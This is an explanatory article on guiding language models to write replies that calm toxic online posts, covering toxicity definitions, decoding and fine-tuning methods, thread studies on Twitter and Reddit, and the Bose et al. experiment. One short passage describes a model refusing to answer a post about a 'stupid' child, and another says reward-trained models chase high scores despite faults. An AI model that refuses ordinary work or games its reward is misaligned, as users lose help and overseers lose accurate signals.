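# Guiding language models to write replies that reduce toxicity in online discussion

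## Toxic posts, and what it means to guide a model's reply

One form of online moderation uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to reply to hostile, or toxic, comments instead of deleting them or suspending their authors. Without guidance, the model may decline to answer, lecture the author, or write something pleasant that has little to do with the post. Researchers in computer science and communication studies look for ways to guide it towards a reply that calms the exchange and still addresses what the person wrote.

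### Toxicity, hate speech, swearing and disagreement

Toxicity is rude, disrespectful or hostile language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, such as "Only an idiot could believe that, so do us all a favour and log off". The definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that has offered a free toxicity classifier, Perspective API, since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* has almost the same wording, with "unreasonable" in place of "hostile". The classifier gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for how likely people are to see it as toxic.

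Evidence is mixed on the part of Perspective API's definition that says toxic comments are likely to make people leave. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, cites an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media. It also cites a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. The same insult apparently drives some readers away and keeps others reading. The definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the labelling scheme for the training comments accepted either one, so a high score is weak evidence that anybody would leave. The service ends after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement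 and Transition Period*, but its definition remains in the studies that adopted it.

Hate speech attacks people for a group identity such as religion or ethnicity, as in "Nobody of that faith should teach in our schools." The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith, so "That faith's dietary rules make no sense" is not hate speech under its definition. International human rights law has no universal definition of the term.

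*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) treats hate speech as one form of toxic language, which works for most cases but less well for hatred expressed politely, like the sentence about teachers above. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) label tone and content separately. They define incivility as a rude or dismissive tone, and intolerance as content that attacks groups or pluralism. Among 2,030 memes, they found both in 31%, incivility alone in 13%, and intolerance in a civil tone in 6%. The memes come from a test set for hate-detection software, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common each type is among memes in general. Still, a filter that checks only tone would miss some intolerant posts and flag some that are rude but not hateful.

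A post can contain a swear word without insulting anyone, as in "This bloody update finally works." Perspective API scores profanity separately from insults, threats and identity attacks, but Bose, Perera and Dorr (2023), in *Detoxifying Online Discourse*, warn that the automatic tools they used often conflated profanity with toxicity.

Disagreement is not toxic in itself either. "I think the ban is a mistake, because small shops will pay for it" may start a long argument without hurting anyone. In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) built models that estimate how controversial a post is and how well it resists toxic replies. Some posts, including political ones, were both highly controversial and resilient, and the resilient posts tended to express gratitude and to hedge. A reply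 can therefore aim to lower toxicity without asking anyone to give up an opinion.

### How a language model writes, and where to guide it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the process as a loop. The model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Always picking the most probable token is greedy decoding. The alternative is sampling, which *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes as a random draw from a shortened list of likely tokens, and which can give a different text on each run. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

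P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A preference for civil sentences over rude ones has to come from the training or from some further signal, because the product itself does not provide one.

Guided generation means producing text with a language model while an added signal pushes the text towards a wanted property. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) include the signal in the probability of each word. If a stands for the wanted property, say low toxicity, the probability at step i becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a). They require the text to have the property and to stay fluent, helpful and varied. The signal can enter through the prompt, the training data, the choice of each word, the choice among finished drafts, or a reward during training.

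The easiest way to guide a reply is through the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A developer puts an instruction before the toxic post, such as "Answer calmly and address the writer's main point". The model conditions every token on the text before it, so the instruction affects the whole reply. The prompt can also include earlier messages from the thread, sample replies, or a label such as "low toxicity".

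Fine-tuning guides a model's replies by training an existing model further on examples of the task, here pairs of a toxic post and a good reply. The training adjusts the parameters so that the good reply becomes more probable after the post. *Foundations of Large Language Models* explains that only the tokens of the reply count towards the error, since the model is supposed to learn to answer the post, not to write it. Fine-tuning can use tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer, which is far less text than the original training takes. The model also picks up the tone of its examples, so it learns sarcasm if they come from a sarcastic forum.

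A developer can also intervene in the choice of each word, while the model is writing. A common method uses a classifier that looks at the unfinished reply and estimates the chance that it will have the wanted property. By Bayes' rule,

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × p(a | x₁, …, xᵢ)

where the first factor on the right comes from the language model and the second from the classifier. Suppose the draft reads "I think you are", and the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.30 and "mistaken" 0.20. The classifier puts the chance of a civil reply at 0.05 after "stupid" and at 0.90 after "mistaken". The products are 0.015 and 0.18, and "mistaken" has gone from the less likely word to one twelve times as likely as its rival.

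Another option is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N replies, a scoring function s gives each a number, and the software keeps the reply with the highest s. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to N. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) mentions an experiment in which picking the best of 1,024 drafts, using a score that imitated human preferences, was competitive with training a model on such preferences. However, this method can only choose among the drafts it has, so if they all fail to address the point, the chosen reply will too.

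With a reward, the scoring happens during training. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training shifts the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. The reward need not come from people's rankings. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a model for rewriting toxic posts that learned from a reward function, on posts for which nobody had written a correct answer. Whatever the source of the reward, the model learns to produce outputs that score well, even when the score misses their faults.

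These methods can be combined freely. Liang and colleagues also cover training a model from scratch for this purpose and altering a model's internal activations as it writes.

### The task in symbols

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, state the task compactly. A thread is a series of messages in order of time, and one of them, m, is toxic. C is the context, everything the system receives besides m. G is the generator, meaning the language model together with its guidance. The reply is

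r = G(m, C)

and it takes the next place in the thread after m.

In their study, C could hold up to two preceding messages, ten earlier posts by the same author, or a short summary of twenty such posts. Combining these options with different kinds of fine-tuning gave 36 versions of G, all based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. When C is empty, G works from the toxic post alone, as most earlier systems did.

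A contextualized reply is written for a particular post, thread or author. A generic reply is the same message sent to many authors, so G ignores both m and C. Cima and colleagues use "generic" more loosely, for replies that a model writes from m without further context. Their comparison of generic and contextualized replies therefore does not compare a stock warning with a model's answer.

### Rewriting, replying and talking in private

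The formula does not specify who reads r or what r is for, and research on "detoxifying" discussion covers at least three activities that are easily confused.

One is rewriting, which produces a new version of a user's own post that keeps its point and drops the hostility. The user remains the speaker. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) explains that this is harder than ordinary guided generation, where any non-toxic continuation will do, because a rewrite must also preserve the post's non-toxic meaning. Bose and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a Reddit comment on abortion whose author tells an opponent that shame tactics "don't work with me, cupcake". Their system's version includes "Your attempts to shame me are ineffective, my friend", which is acceptable, but later adds "You should be ashamed of your own choice", which contradicts the author's argument against shaming. They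 call their method guided response generation because the model learns to produce a comment as a response to the post above it. The name is easy to confuse with the next activity.

Counterspeech is a direct, public reply that challenges or tries to calm a hateful or toxic post. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, describe it by who speaks, with what strategy, to whom and for what purpose. They give sample replies to an invented post claiming that immigrants steal the country's resources. One says that migrants on the whole pay more into public finances than they take out; others use humour, a question or a warning. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, sort the goals by recipient: solidarity for victims, encouragement for bystanders to step in, and persuasion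 or deterrence for the post's author. A reply may influence bystanders even if the author stays just as angry. Schirch and colleagues also complain, with reason, that researchers rarely say which goal they mean, and that terms vary from paper to paper. Counternarratives, for instance, are broader stories against an ideology and need not answer any particular post.

In a private conversation, the target is the author's later behaviour. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed for toxicity to talk with a chatbot, then followed their commenting for a month. The generator runs once per turn in this setting, and C grows with each turn. Foote and colleagues suggest that privacy could make a chatbot more persuasive than a public rebuke, since people disclose more when they do not fear judgement. They also cite earlier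 research on Reddit in which over two-thirds of the accounts that posted extremely toxic content did so only occasionally. If that is typical, many people who write toxic posts are otherwise ordinary participants who might be persuaded to change.

Success in one of these activities is poor evidence of success in another. A well-written rewrite of a post does not show that the person who wrote the post will be more civil next month, and a thread can become less hostile because the angriest person left it.

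### Removal, bans and refusal

Deleting a post removes its text from the discussion, which a reply cannot do. This makes deletion better than a reply when a post contains a credible threat or someone's home address. The case for deleting ordinary rudeness is weaker. *Text Detoxification* notes that blocking and removal produce false positives and draw criticism for limiting free expression. A ban removes the person, but Foote and colleagues point to evidence that punitive measures can drive users to more extreme communities.

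A guided reply leaves the post up and its author on the platform. Chung and colleagues stress that counterspeech in general needs no special power over the platform, so a volunteer or a charity can use guided replies as well as a company can. People have written such replies by hand for years, but according to Cima and colleagues, the work is emotionally draining, exposes the writer to retaliation, and cannot keep up with the volume of toxic posts. These problems are the main argument for having a model do some of the work.

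A model may refuse to write the requested reply because the input is offensive. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon, and a request to answer an insult necessarily contains the insult. Liang and colleagues give the example of the remark "His child is really stupid", to which one model output is "I can't answer". This is harmless but doesn't help anyone. They prefer an output that tells the speaker not to say such things, adds that everyone has areas to improve, and offers to look for a solution. That output is more useful, but it opens with a reprimand and never asks what the child did. Guidance is an attempt to get a better reply than either of these.

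### Low toxicity, relevance and authenticity

Cima and colleagues list nine desirable or relevant properties of a model's counterspeech, from politeness to truthfulness. Three aims cause most of the conflict: low toxicity, relevance (how closely the reply addresses the post's content), and authenticity (how much it reads as if a member of the community wrote it).

The goals of low toxicity and relevance conflict, because the safest reply to an angry post about immigration doesn't mention immigration. "Let's all be kind to each other" will offend almost no one, but it would fit any post. A reply that addresses the claim has to name the group being accused, repeat part of the accusation and disagree with it. Each step brings the reply closer to language that people may find hostile or that may raise an automatic toxicity score.

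Sounding authentic can also conflict with reducing toxicity. Members of many forums swear, tease and write in fragments, and a model that copies them closely will copy some of their rudeness. A model that avoids rudeness tends to sound like a moderator or an automated notice, and Bose and colleagues believe that this tone does less to improve a discussion. Cima and colleagues add that people may react badly if they feel that a machine has deceived or dismissed them. Replies that pass for a member's own can also provoke this reaction, because they are more deceptive if nobody discloses where they came from.

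A reply could meet all three aims and still fail, because a polite, on-topic comment in the forum's own style might agree with the bigot. Researchers therefore also assess adequacy, which is how suitable a reply is as an intervention against the toxic post.

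## What real threads show about the first reply to a toxic post

A guided reply is worth writing only if the first reply to a toxic post can change what follows. Much of the evidence comes from threads in which no researcher intervened, where hostile first replies tend to precede more hostility. But the link is much weaker than some published figures suggest, and some link would appear even if replies had no influence.

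### How people on Twitter respond to an attack

*Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2022) draws on 79,799 Twitter conversations from August and September 2021. In 10,953 of them, the original poster was the target of a toxic reply. Of these targets, 60.3% replied in their own thread, compared with 47.4% of other original posters, and 14.5% posted at least one toxic reply, compared with 4.4%. About 31% of the targets took no observable action, and 12.4% unfollowed at least one attacker. The raw percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the attacked threads averaged 16 tweets and the others 5, so the targets had more to reply to. After adjustment for thread size, original posters who received more toxic replies still posted more of them.

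Other users seldom challenged the attacker respectfully. *The Power of Social Norms* (Aleksandric, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 200 Twitter conversations in which a toxic reply had drawn further replies. Two annotators judged that the toxic reply attacked a person or group in only 61 of them. The other toxic replies had received high toxicity scores because of swearing or insults to things such as films. Among the 1,440 replies in the 61 conversations, the annotators found 20 that respectfully challenged the attacker, for example by correcting a misunderstanding or defending the target. These appeared in 12 of the conversations.

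The share of conversations, about 20%, is the more useful figure because many of the 1,440 replies may have had nothing to do with the attack. The sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%. The examples also show that a polite reply can be met with another insult. After an insulting tweet about vaccines and schools, one user replied that vaccination was a personal choice and asked for respect, and the next reply asked whether that user was stupid.

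### The first reply and the rest of the thread

The most dramatic figures come from *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues, 2021). Of its 85,389 Twitter conversations from three days in April 2020, 19,702 contained a toxic tweet. The next reply was non-toxic in 50% of these and toxic in 16%, and the other 34% had no further reply. The mean toxicity of "the rest of replies" was 0.91 after a toxic reply and 0.03 after a non-toxic one, which would make the first reply almost decisive.

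However, these means almost certainly include the first reply itself. The accompanying regression uses all 12,999 conversations with a next reply, and about 70% of the toxic conversations had only two tweets. In a thread with only a toxic tweet and one answer, that answer is the only tweet to average, so it contributes 1 if it is toxic and 0 if it isn't, whatever influence replies have. The data also contain only direct replies to the opening tweet, in chronological order. When the toxic tweet was one of those replies, the "first reply" to it was the next answer to the opening tweet, and its writer may never have seen the toxic tweet.

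*The Power of Social Norms* compares the toxicity score of the first answer to a toxic reply with the share of toxic replies after that answer, which is itself left out of the share. Its main dataset has 9,107 conversations from 2021 and 2023, each with a non-toxic opening tweet and at least one reply that scored 0.7 or more on Perspective API. Aleksandric and colleagues made the comparison in the 2,230 threads that went on long enough. An increase in the first answer's score from 0 to 1 was associated with a rise of five percentage points in the share of toxic replies. The regression, including all its control variables, explained 2.3% of the variation.

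The equivalent coefficient in the 2020 data was 0.87. The two studies also differ in their samples and toxicity measures, but most of the drop probably comes from no longer counting the first reply as one of its own consequences. The association is small, but it appeared in both 2021 and 2023, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Deeper in the thread

Reddit's long reply chains make it possible to see how far toxicity spreads. Shankaran and Sharma (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, studied 800 popular posts and their 1.1 million comments in eight communities that tolerate profanity. An automatic classifier labelled 27.9% of the replies to toxic comments as toxic, against 19.3% of the replies to non-toxic ones. They also tried to predict each comment's toxicity score from the five comments above it. The coefficient was 0.114 for the comment directly above, 0.097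 for the one before that, and below 0.05 for each of the other three. Average toxicity levelled off about three replies deep. If these patterns reflect influence, comments mostly affect the replies just below them, and a calming reply would have to come early.

Shankaran and Sharma also report a correlation of 0.63 between a comment's toxicity and its "toxic accumulation", an average score for the comment and the whole branch below it. This correlation has the same flaw as the 0.91 and 0.03 on Twitter, because the average includes the comment's own toxicity. When a comment has a single reply, its own score makes up half of the average.

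Human labels confirm that toxic comments draw toxic replies. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) analysed 1.25 million news-site comments rated by crowd workers. Counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters said so, they found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to non-toxic ones. With only one rater per comment, the ratio fell to 1.63.

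Automatic labels can distort such findings. Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. Deeper replies address people more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points per level of depth under Haiku's labels, while it fell slightly under the human labels. This bias matters for research on calming replies because they usually have to address the attacker as "you".

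Thread length, too, was linked to toxicity in a small study of GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The median was 11 comments in toxic threads and 6 in others. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) covers 124,757 conversations and found a considerably weaker link.

### Why a calm thread does not prove that the reply calmed it

Milder posts attract milder replies, and they would probably lead to milder threads whatever the reply. Suppose that replies have no effect. Of 100 slightly rude posts, 80 get a calm first reply, and 10% of the threads turn hostile whether the reply is calm or not. Of 100 vicious posts, only 20 get a calm first reply, and 50% of the threads turn hostile. Taken together, 18 of the 100 threads with a calm first reply turn hostile, against 42 of the 100 with a hostile one, and the difference comes entirely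 from the posts.

The general version is short. Let Y(c) be how hostile the rest of a thread would be after a calm first reply, and Y(h) how hostile it would be after a hostile one. E stands for an average, and the bar for "among threads that got". Then

E[Y | calm] − E[Y | hostile] = E[Y(c) − Y(h) | calm] + (E[Y(h) | calm] − E[Y(h) | hostile])

The left side is the gap researchers observe. The first term on the right is the effect of the calm replies on the threads that got them. The bracket is how much the two groups of threads would have differed if every thread had got a hostile reply. In the example, the effect is zero and the bracket is −24 points. Statisticians call this bias confounding, and the harshness of the post is only one possible source. The topic, the forum's rules and the presence of a moderator could also influence both the first reply and the rest of the thread.

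Regression and matching are meant to remove the bracket by comparing similar posts. If researchers compare slightly rude posts only with each other, and vicious posts only with each other, the gap in the example disappears. This works for causes they have measured well, as long as similar posts sometimes get one kind of reply and sometimes the other, but it can't remove the influence of something nobody recorded.

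Aleksandric and colleagues adjusted for the opening author's account, the topic, and the width and depth of the conversation, but not for how harsh the toxic reply was beyond the 0.7 threshold, which is probably the most important confounder. Width and depth are also questionable controls, because a thread keeps growing after the first reply and its final shape may partly result from that reply. Someone who opens with an insult may also post several more, making the rest of the thread more toxic even if nobody else follows their example.

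*C³T* (2026) uses a model of conversation trees to estimate how adding or removing a feature of a comment, such as a correction or an attack, would change later negativity. Estimated negativity was lower with early corrections and evidence, and higher with attacks. These estimates are conditional on the measured context, so they have the same problem.

Threads and people missing from the data cause a different problem. For the Twitter datasets, the researchers discarded conversations with hidden or deleted replies because they couldn't tell whether those replies were toxic. In the 2021 sample, authors' replies were more likely to disappear from threads where more of the nested replies were toxic, so some of the worst threads are probably missing.

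The analysis of the rest of the thread also excluded 1,729 conversations in which someone answered the toxic reply but too little followed to measure. Some of those answers may have settled the quarrel and others may have driven the target away, but the data look the same in both cases. Even in the remaining threads, the tone may improve because the person under attack has left. Adjusting for the topic or the author's account does not recover deleted insults or show why someone stopped writing.

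### Newcomers to hate groups

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024) used matching more thoroughly in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*. They studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hate subreddits (Reddit forums devoted to hatred of some group) contained hate speech. They formed 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers, in which one received counterspeech, one received another kind of reply and one received no reply. They matched newcomers on 13 variables, including the comment's meaning and sentiment, its place in the thread, how busy the thread was, and the newcomer's earlier activity on Reddit. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to identify counterspeech, and a hand check found that 81% of the replies it flagged were counterspeech.

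Hickey and colleagues measured whether the newcomer posted again in a different thread of the same subreddit. They ignored further posts in the original thread, since an argument can keep someone there without making them a regular. Counterspeech lowered the estimated probability of posting elsewhere in the subreddit by 2.0 percentage points, while replies containing hate speech raised it by 3.1 points. The effect of counterspeech is small, but it is evidence against the worry that opposition makes newcomers more committed.

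Tone mattered more within the original thread. On average, the counterspeech was 88% more toxic than replies in the same subreddits that were neither counterspeech nor hate speech, and more toxic replies were more likely to draw a toxic response. Mild counterspeech also drew toxic responses more often than equally mild replies of other kinds, so even polite disagreement in a hate forum seems to cause some hostility in the short run. When the sample included only non-toxic counterspeech, the effect on staying was still −2.0 points. For toxic counterspeech alone, the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether there was an effect.

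Matching on 13 variables removes many alternative explanations, but not all. Newcomers who already had doubts may have written comments that invited argument in ways the variables miss. One of the variables, the comment's net upvotes, is also a problem, because people vote after the comment is posted and may be reacting partly to the reply. The data also don't show where people went, so a newcomer who left for a more extreme website looks the same as one who lost interest in hatred.

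### Two outcomes: conversation incivility and non-hateful re-entry

To compare how well replies worked, researchers need to measure what came next. They have settled on two main measures, which they use to answer different questions.

Conversation incivility describes the whole discussion after a reply. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, define it for a reply r as

S(r) = αU(r) − (1 − α)C(r), where U(r) = Σᵢ √uᵢ and C(r) = Σᵢ √cᵢ

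Here uᵢ and cᵢ are the numbers of uncivil and civil comments by user i after the reply. Because of the square root, four uncivil comments from four people add 4 to U, while four from one person add 2. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.8, so civil comments from four different people cancel one uncivil comment. They say this value is a choice and that a platform could pick another.

They applied the formula to 34,115 replies to hateful Reddit comments. In a test on pairs of threads, it matched human judgments of which thread was more uncivil 94.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the plain percentage of uncivil comments. The test used only the 194 pairs on which both judges agreed, so it left out the hardest cases. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024) builds on this work by also looking at specific prosocial and antisocial behaviours in the later comments.

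If nobody comments after the reply, S is 0, which Yu and colleagues class as medium incivility. A reply that ends a quarrel at once therefore scores worse than one that starts a long, mostly friendly discussion with a few insults. This scoring is defensible if the aim is good discussion, but less so if the aim is to stop a fight.

Replies that preceded very uncivil threads contained more second-person pronouns, negations and angry words. Yu and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the incivility, and there were plenty of exceptions. Some insulting replies preceded civil discussions. In another thread, a user answered a string of insults with "Calling others cancer is taking it too far" and a polite reminder of the rules, but a highly uncivil discussion followed.

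Non-hateful re-entry means that the attacker, the author of the hateful post, comes back after the reply and writes something that isn't hateful. *Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,723 pairs of hateful comments and counterspeech on Reddit. The attacker returned without hate in 47% of cases, returned with hate in 20%, and did not return in 33%.

These percentages apply only to conversations that continued, because Song and colleagues excluded counterspeech that nobody answered. Among all attackers who meet counterspeech, the share who never return must be higher. Also, a comment counted as hateful only if three classifiers all labeled it hateful, so an attacker can come back sarcastic, or just as prejudiced, and still count as "non-hateful".

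In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) use both measures and train classifiers to predict them from the post and the reply. They look for re-entry only among the direct responses to the counterspeech, but calculate incivility from every comment below it. The two measures can easily diverge. If the attacker apologises while five bystanders start insulting each other, the reply does well on re-entry and badly on incivility.

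## A generation experiment with toxicity labels and community data

In 2023, Bose and colleagues trained a language model to write calm replies that suit the forum, using Reddit discussions of abortion with a toxicity label on each post. They called the work preliminary, and their models are now several generations old. But their raters judged the same outputs for toxicity, relevance and authenticity, so the experiment gives a rough measure of how those aims trade off.

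The main versions of the system rewrite a reply that a person has already written, despite the name "guided response generation". In the notation G(m, C), m is the post above the reply, toxic or not, and C includes a summary of the reply that the model has to produce. Because they need this summary, these versions can't answer a post until a person has replied to it.

### The Reddit data

Bose and colleagues collected posts and comments over a year from r/prochoice and r/prolife, subreddits on opposite sides of the abortion debate. They checked daily which items moderators had removed and kept deleted items in the data. r/prochoice supplied 116,293 items.

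Ready-made models then gave each item a summary, an emotion, a sentiment and a toxicity score. The toxicity score came from Detoxify, an open-source classifier by the moderation company Unitary. Posts that scored above 0.5 got the label "high toxicity" and the others "low toxicity". Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.33 and 0.66 would have changed at most 7% of the labels, since 81% of posts scored below 0.33 and 12% above 0.66.

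Such clear-cut scores can still be wrong. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's developers report that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". They found that an insult or swear word almost always produces a high score, whatever the writer's intent. In this experiment, the label "high toxicity" therefore often means only that a post contains a rude word.

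The training set had 65,292 low-toxicity and 11,936 high-toxicity posts, and the test set had 18,631 and 3,435. About 15% of the posts in each set were highly toxic. A reply was included in a set only if its parent, the post it answered, was in the same set, so that the training data would not contain half of a test exchange.

These sets were meant to hold 70% and 20% of the data, which implies a pool of about 110,000 posts. r/prochoice alone supplied more than that, so the final experiment may have used little or nothing from r/prolife, and its results are best read as evidence about one community.

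### Templates and labels

Bose and colleagues used T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters that Google released in 2019. They filled in a template for each reply and trained the model to continue it with the reply's real text. They trained a separate copy of the model for each template, going through the data five times.

| Template | What the model received |
|---|---|
| PC | The parent post |
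| PCS | The parent post, with summaries of the parent and the reply |
| PCTS | The same as PCS, with a toxicity label for the parent and for the reply |
| PCTS+ChatGPT | The same as PCTS, with a rephrasing by ChatGPT instead of summaries |

A completed PCTS prompt gives a summary of the parent, then the words "A low toxicity post:" and the parent itself, then a summary of the reply, and ends with "A low toxicity reply:". The model then writes the reply. During training, the label matches the real reply's toxicity, so the model learns which wording tends to follow "low toxicity" and which follows "high toxicity". To detoxify a reply, the user keeps its summary and sets its label to low. This is guided generation with the wanted property, a, written into the prompt in ordinary words.

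The method doesn't need pairs of toxic posts and polite rewrites, which are expensive to produce by hand. But without them, the model is never trained on an example of detoxification. To detoxify a reply, the model is given its summary with a "low toxicity" label, but in training the summaries of toxic replies always came with a "high toxicity" label. If the summary repeats the insult, it conflicts with the "low toxicity" label, and training doesn't teach the model which to follow.

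In PCTS+ChatGPT, ChatGPT was told to rephrase the reply "to be less toxic", and T5-large then used the result as its guide to the content. Bose and colleagues trained their own model because ChatGPT sounded like a moderator and because the big commercial chatbots were closed and kept changing, which made prompts unreliable.

### "People are not incubators!"

In one example, the post was "People are not incubators!" and the real reply agreed, calling the anti-abortion bills "horribly sexist". The systems produced the following replies.

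| What the system received | Output |
|---|---|
| Parent only (PC) | "[deleted]" |
| Parent and toxicity labels, set to high | "I'm not a person, but I am an incubator." |
| Parent and toxicity labels, set to low | "[deleted]" |
| Parent and summaries (PCS) | "These anti-abortion bills are gonna make us all sick." |
| Parent, summaries and labels (PCTS), set to high | "These anti-abortion bills are f***ing insane." |
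| Parent, summaries and labels (PCTS), set to low | "These anti-abortion bills are causing women to die from unsafe abortions." |
| The real reply, rephrased by ChatGPT alone | The bills are discriminatory towards women |
| ChatGPT's rephrasing and labels (PCTS+ChatGPT) | ChatGPT's sentence, followed by an objection to a claim that nobody had made |

Reddit shows "[deleted]" in place of a comment whose text is gone. Bose and colleagues do not explain why it appears here, but the likely cause is the deleted items in the training data. People can answer a post in so many ways that any particular sentence has a tiny probability, but the placeholder is always the same text. Even if only a few percent of the training replies were deleted, "[deleted]" would be far more probable than any real sentence, and a model given only the parent post has little information that would make another reply more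 likely.

The label made this worse. A placeholder contains no rude words, so it presumably got a low toxicity score and counted as a good example of a low-toxicity reply. When the label was set to high, the same system did write a sentence, though it made no sense.

Once the model had a summary of the real reply, every output was about the bills. However, none of the outputs from PCS or PCTS kept the charge of sexism. The low-toxicity version replaced it with the claim that the bills are killing women, which contains no swearing but is a more serious accusation than the author's. Someone who supports the bills could well find it more provocative than the original.

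The example is also an easy test because the original reply had little to detoxify. It criticises legislation, agrees with the parent post and insults nobody in the thread. A reply that attacked the parent post's author would have been a harder test.

### How much of the original survived

Bose and colleagues used BLEURT, an automatic metric, to measure how close each output stayed to the original reply. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, describe it as a model that predicts how a person would rate a candidate sentence against a reference sentence. Older metrics mostly counted shared words and so marked down good paraphrases. BLEURT uses the language model BERT to turn the two sentences into a list of numbers, v, and then computes

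predicted rating = Wv + b

where training adjusts W, b and BERT itself to bring the predictions close to real human ratings. Because such ratings are scarce, Sellam and colleagues first trained the model on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences. They had made these by refilling gaps, dropping words, or translating a sentence into another language and back.

According to Google Research's documentation, the recommended version of the software scores a random output at roughly 0 and a perfect one at 1. Other versions give different scores, and Bose and colleagues do not name the version they used, so their figures are only comparable with each other.

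| System | Guide to the reply's content | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| PC | None | 0.196 |
| PTS (parent, its summary and toxicity) | None | 0.201 |
| PCS | Summary | 0.456 |
| PCTS, label high | Summary | 0.433 |
| PCTS, label low | Summary | 0.438 |
| ChatGPT alone | Full reply | 0.432 |
| PCTS+ChatGPT, label high | ChatGPT's rephrasing | 0.357 |
| PCTS+ChatGPT, label low | ChatGPT's rephrasing | 0.366 |

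The summary of the reply made by far the biggest difference, more than doubling the score, because without it the model had to guess what one particular person had said. The low scores of PC and PTS show only that their replies differed from the person's actual reply, not that they were bad.

Switching the label from high to low changed the BLEURT score by less than 0.01. Bose and colleagues conclude that BLEURT is not sensitive to differences in constructiveness or sentiment. They may be right, but the scores would also be close if the label barely changed the text, or if both settings distorted the meaning by about the same amount. In the incubator example, "insane" and "causing women to die" are both fairly far in meaning from "sexist".

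Another weakness of BLEURT for this task is that the reference is the original reply, insults included, so a system that copied the reply word for word would score best. A detoxifying rewrite is meant to differ somewhat from the original, and BLEURT does not distinguish this intended difference from the loss of the author's point.

### What the raters thought

Five annotators rated a total of 300 outputs from PCS, PCTS and PCTS+ChatGPT for constructiveness and relevance on scales from 1 to 5. Two annotators rated each output. The constructiveness scale ranged from text likely to add to hostility to text likely to encourage constructive dialogue. The relevance scale measured how appropriate the output was as a reply to the parent post.

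| Scale | PCS | PCTS | PCTS+ChatGPT | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 2.57 | 2.54 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 3.14 | 3.25 | 3.71 | 0.44 |
| Authenticity | 3.79 | 3.68 | 3.39 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 0.46 |

Adding toxicity labels barely changed constructiveness, which averaged 2.57 without them and 2.54 with them. Both averages are on the toxic side of the scale's midpoint. Adding ChatGPT's rephrasing raised constructiveness to 3.32 and relevance to 3.71. Authenticity fell to 3.39, and most of that drop came with ChatGPT's text, since authenticity was still 3.68 with the labels alone.

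The calmer text was less authentic but stayed relevant, probably because of the experiment's design. The real reply already addressed the parent post, and ChatGPT was given all of it, so the system only had to preserve relevance. A model that answers a toxic post from scratch has to find something relevant to say, and this experiment is poor evidence of how well it would avoid bland replies that fit any post.

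PCTS+ChatGPT had the highest relevance rating but a lower BLEURT score than PCTS. Its outputs apparently suited the parent comment better but moved further from what the person had written, as in the incubator example, where the system added an objection the person had not made.

#### Which label did the raters see?

Bose and colleagues do not say whether the PCTS outputs all used the "low toxicity" label. If they all did, the flat constructiveness rating is a clear failure. If the label was set to high, we would expect an average no better than without labels. If the raters saw a mixture, the average could have hidden a real benefit from the low setting. Bose and colleagues also do not report what share of the 300 outputs came from toxic originals.

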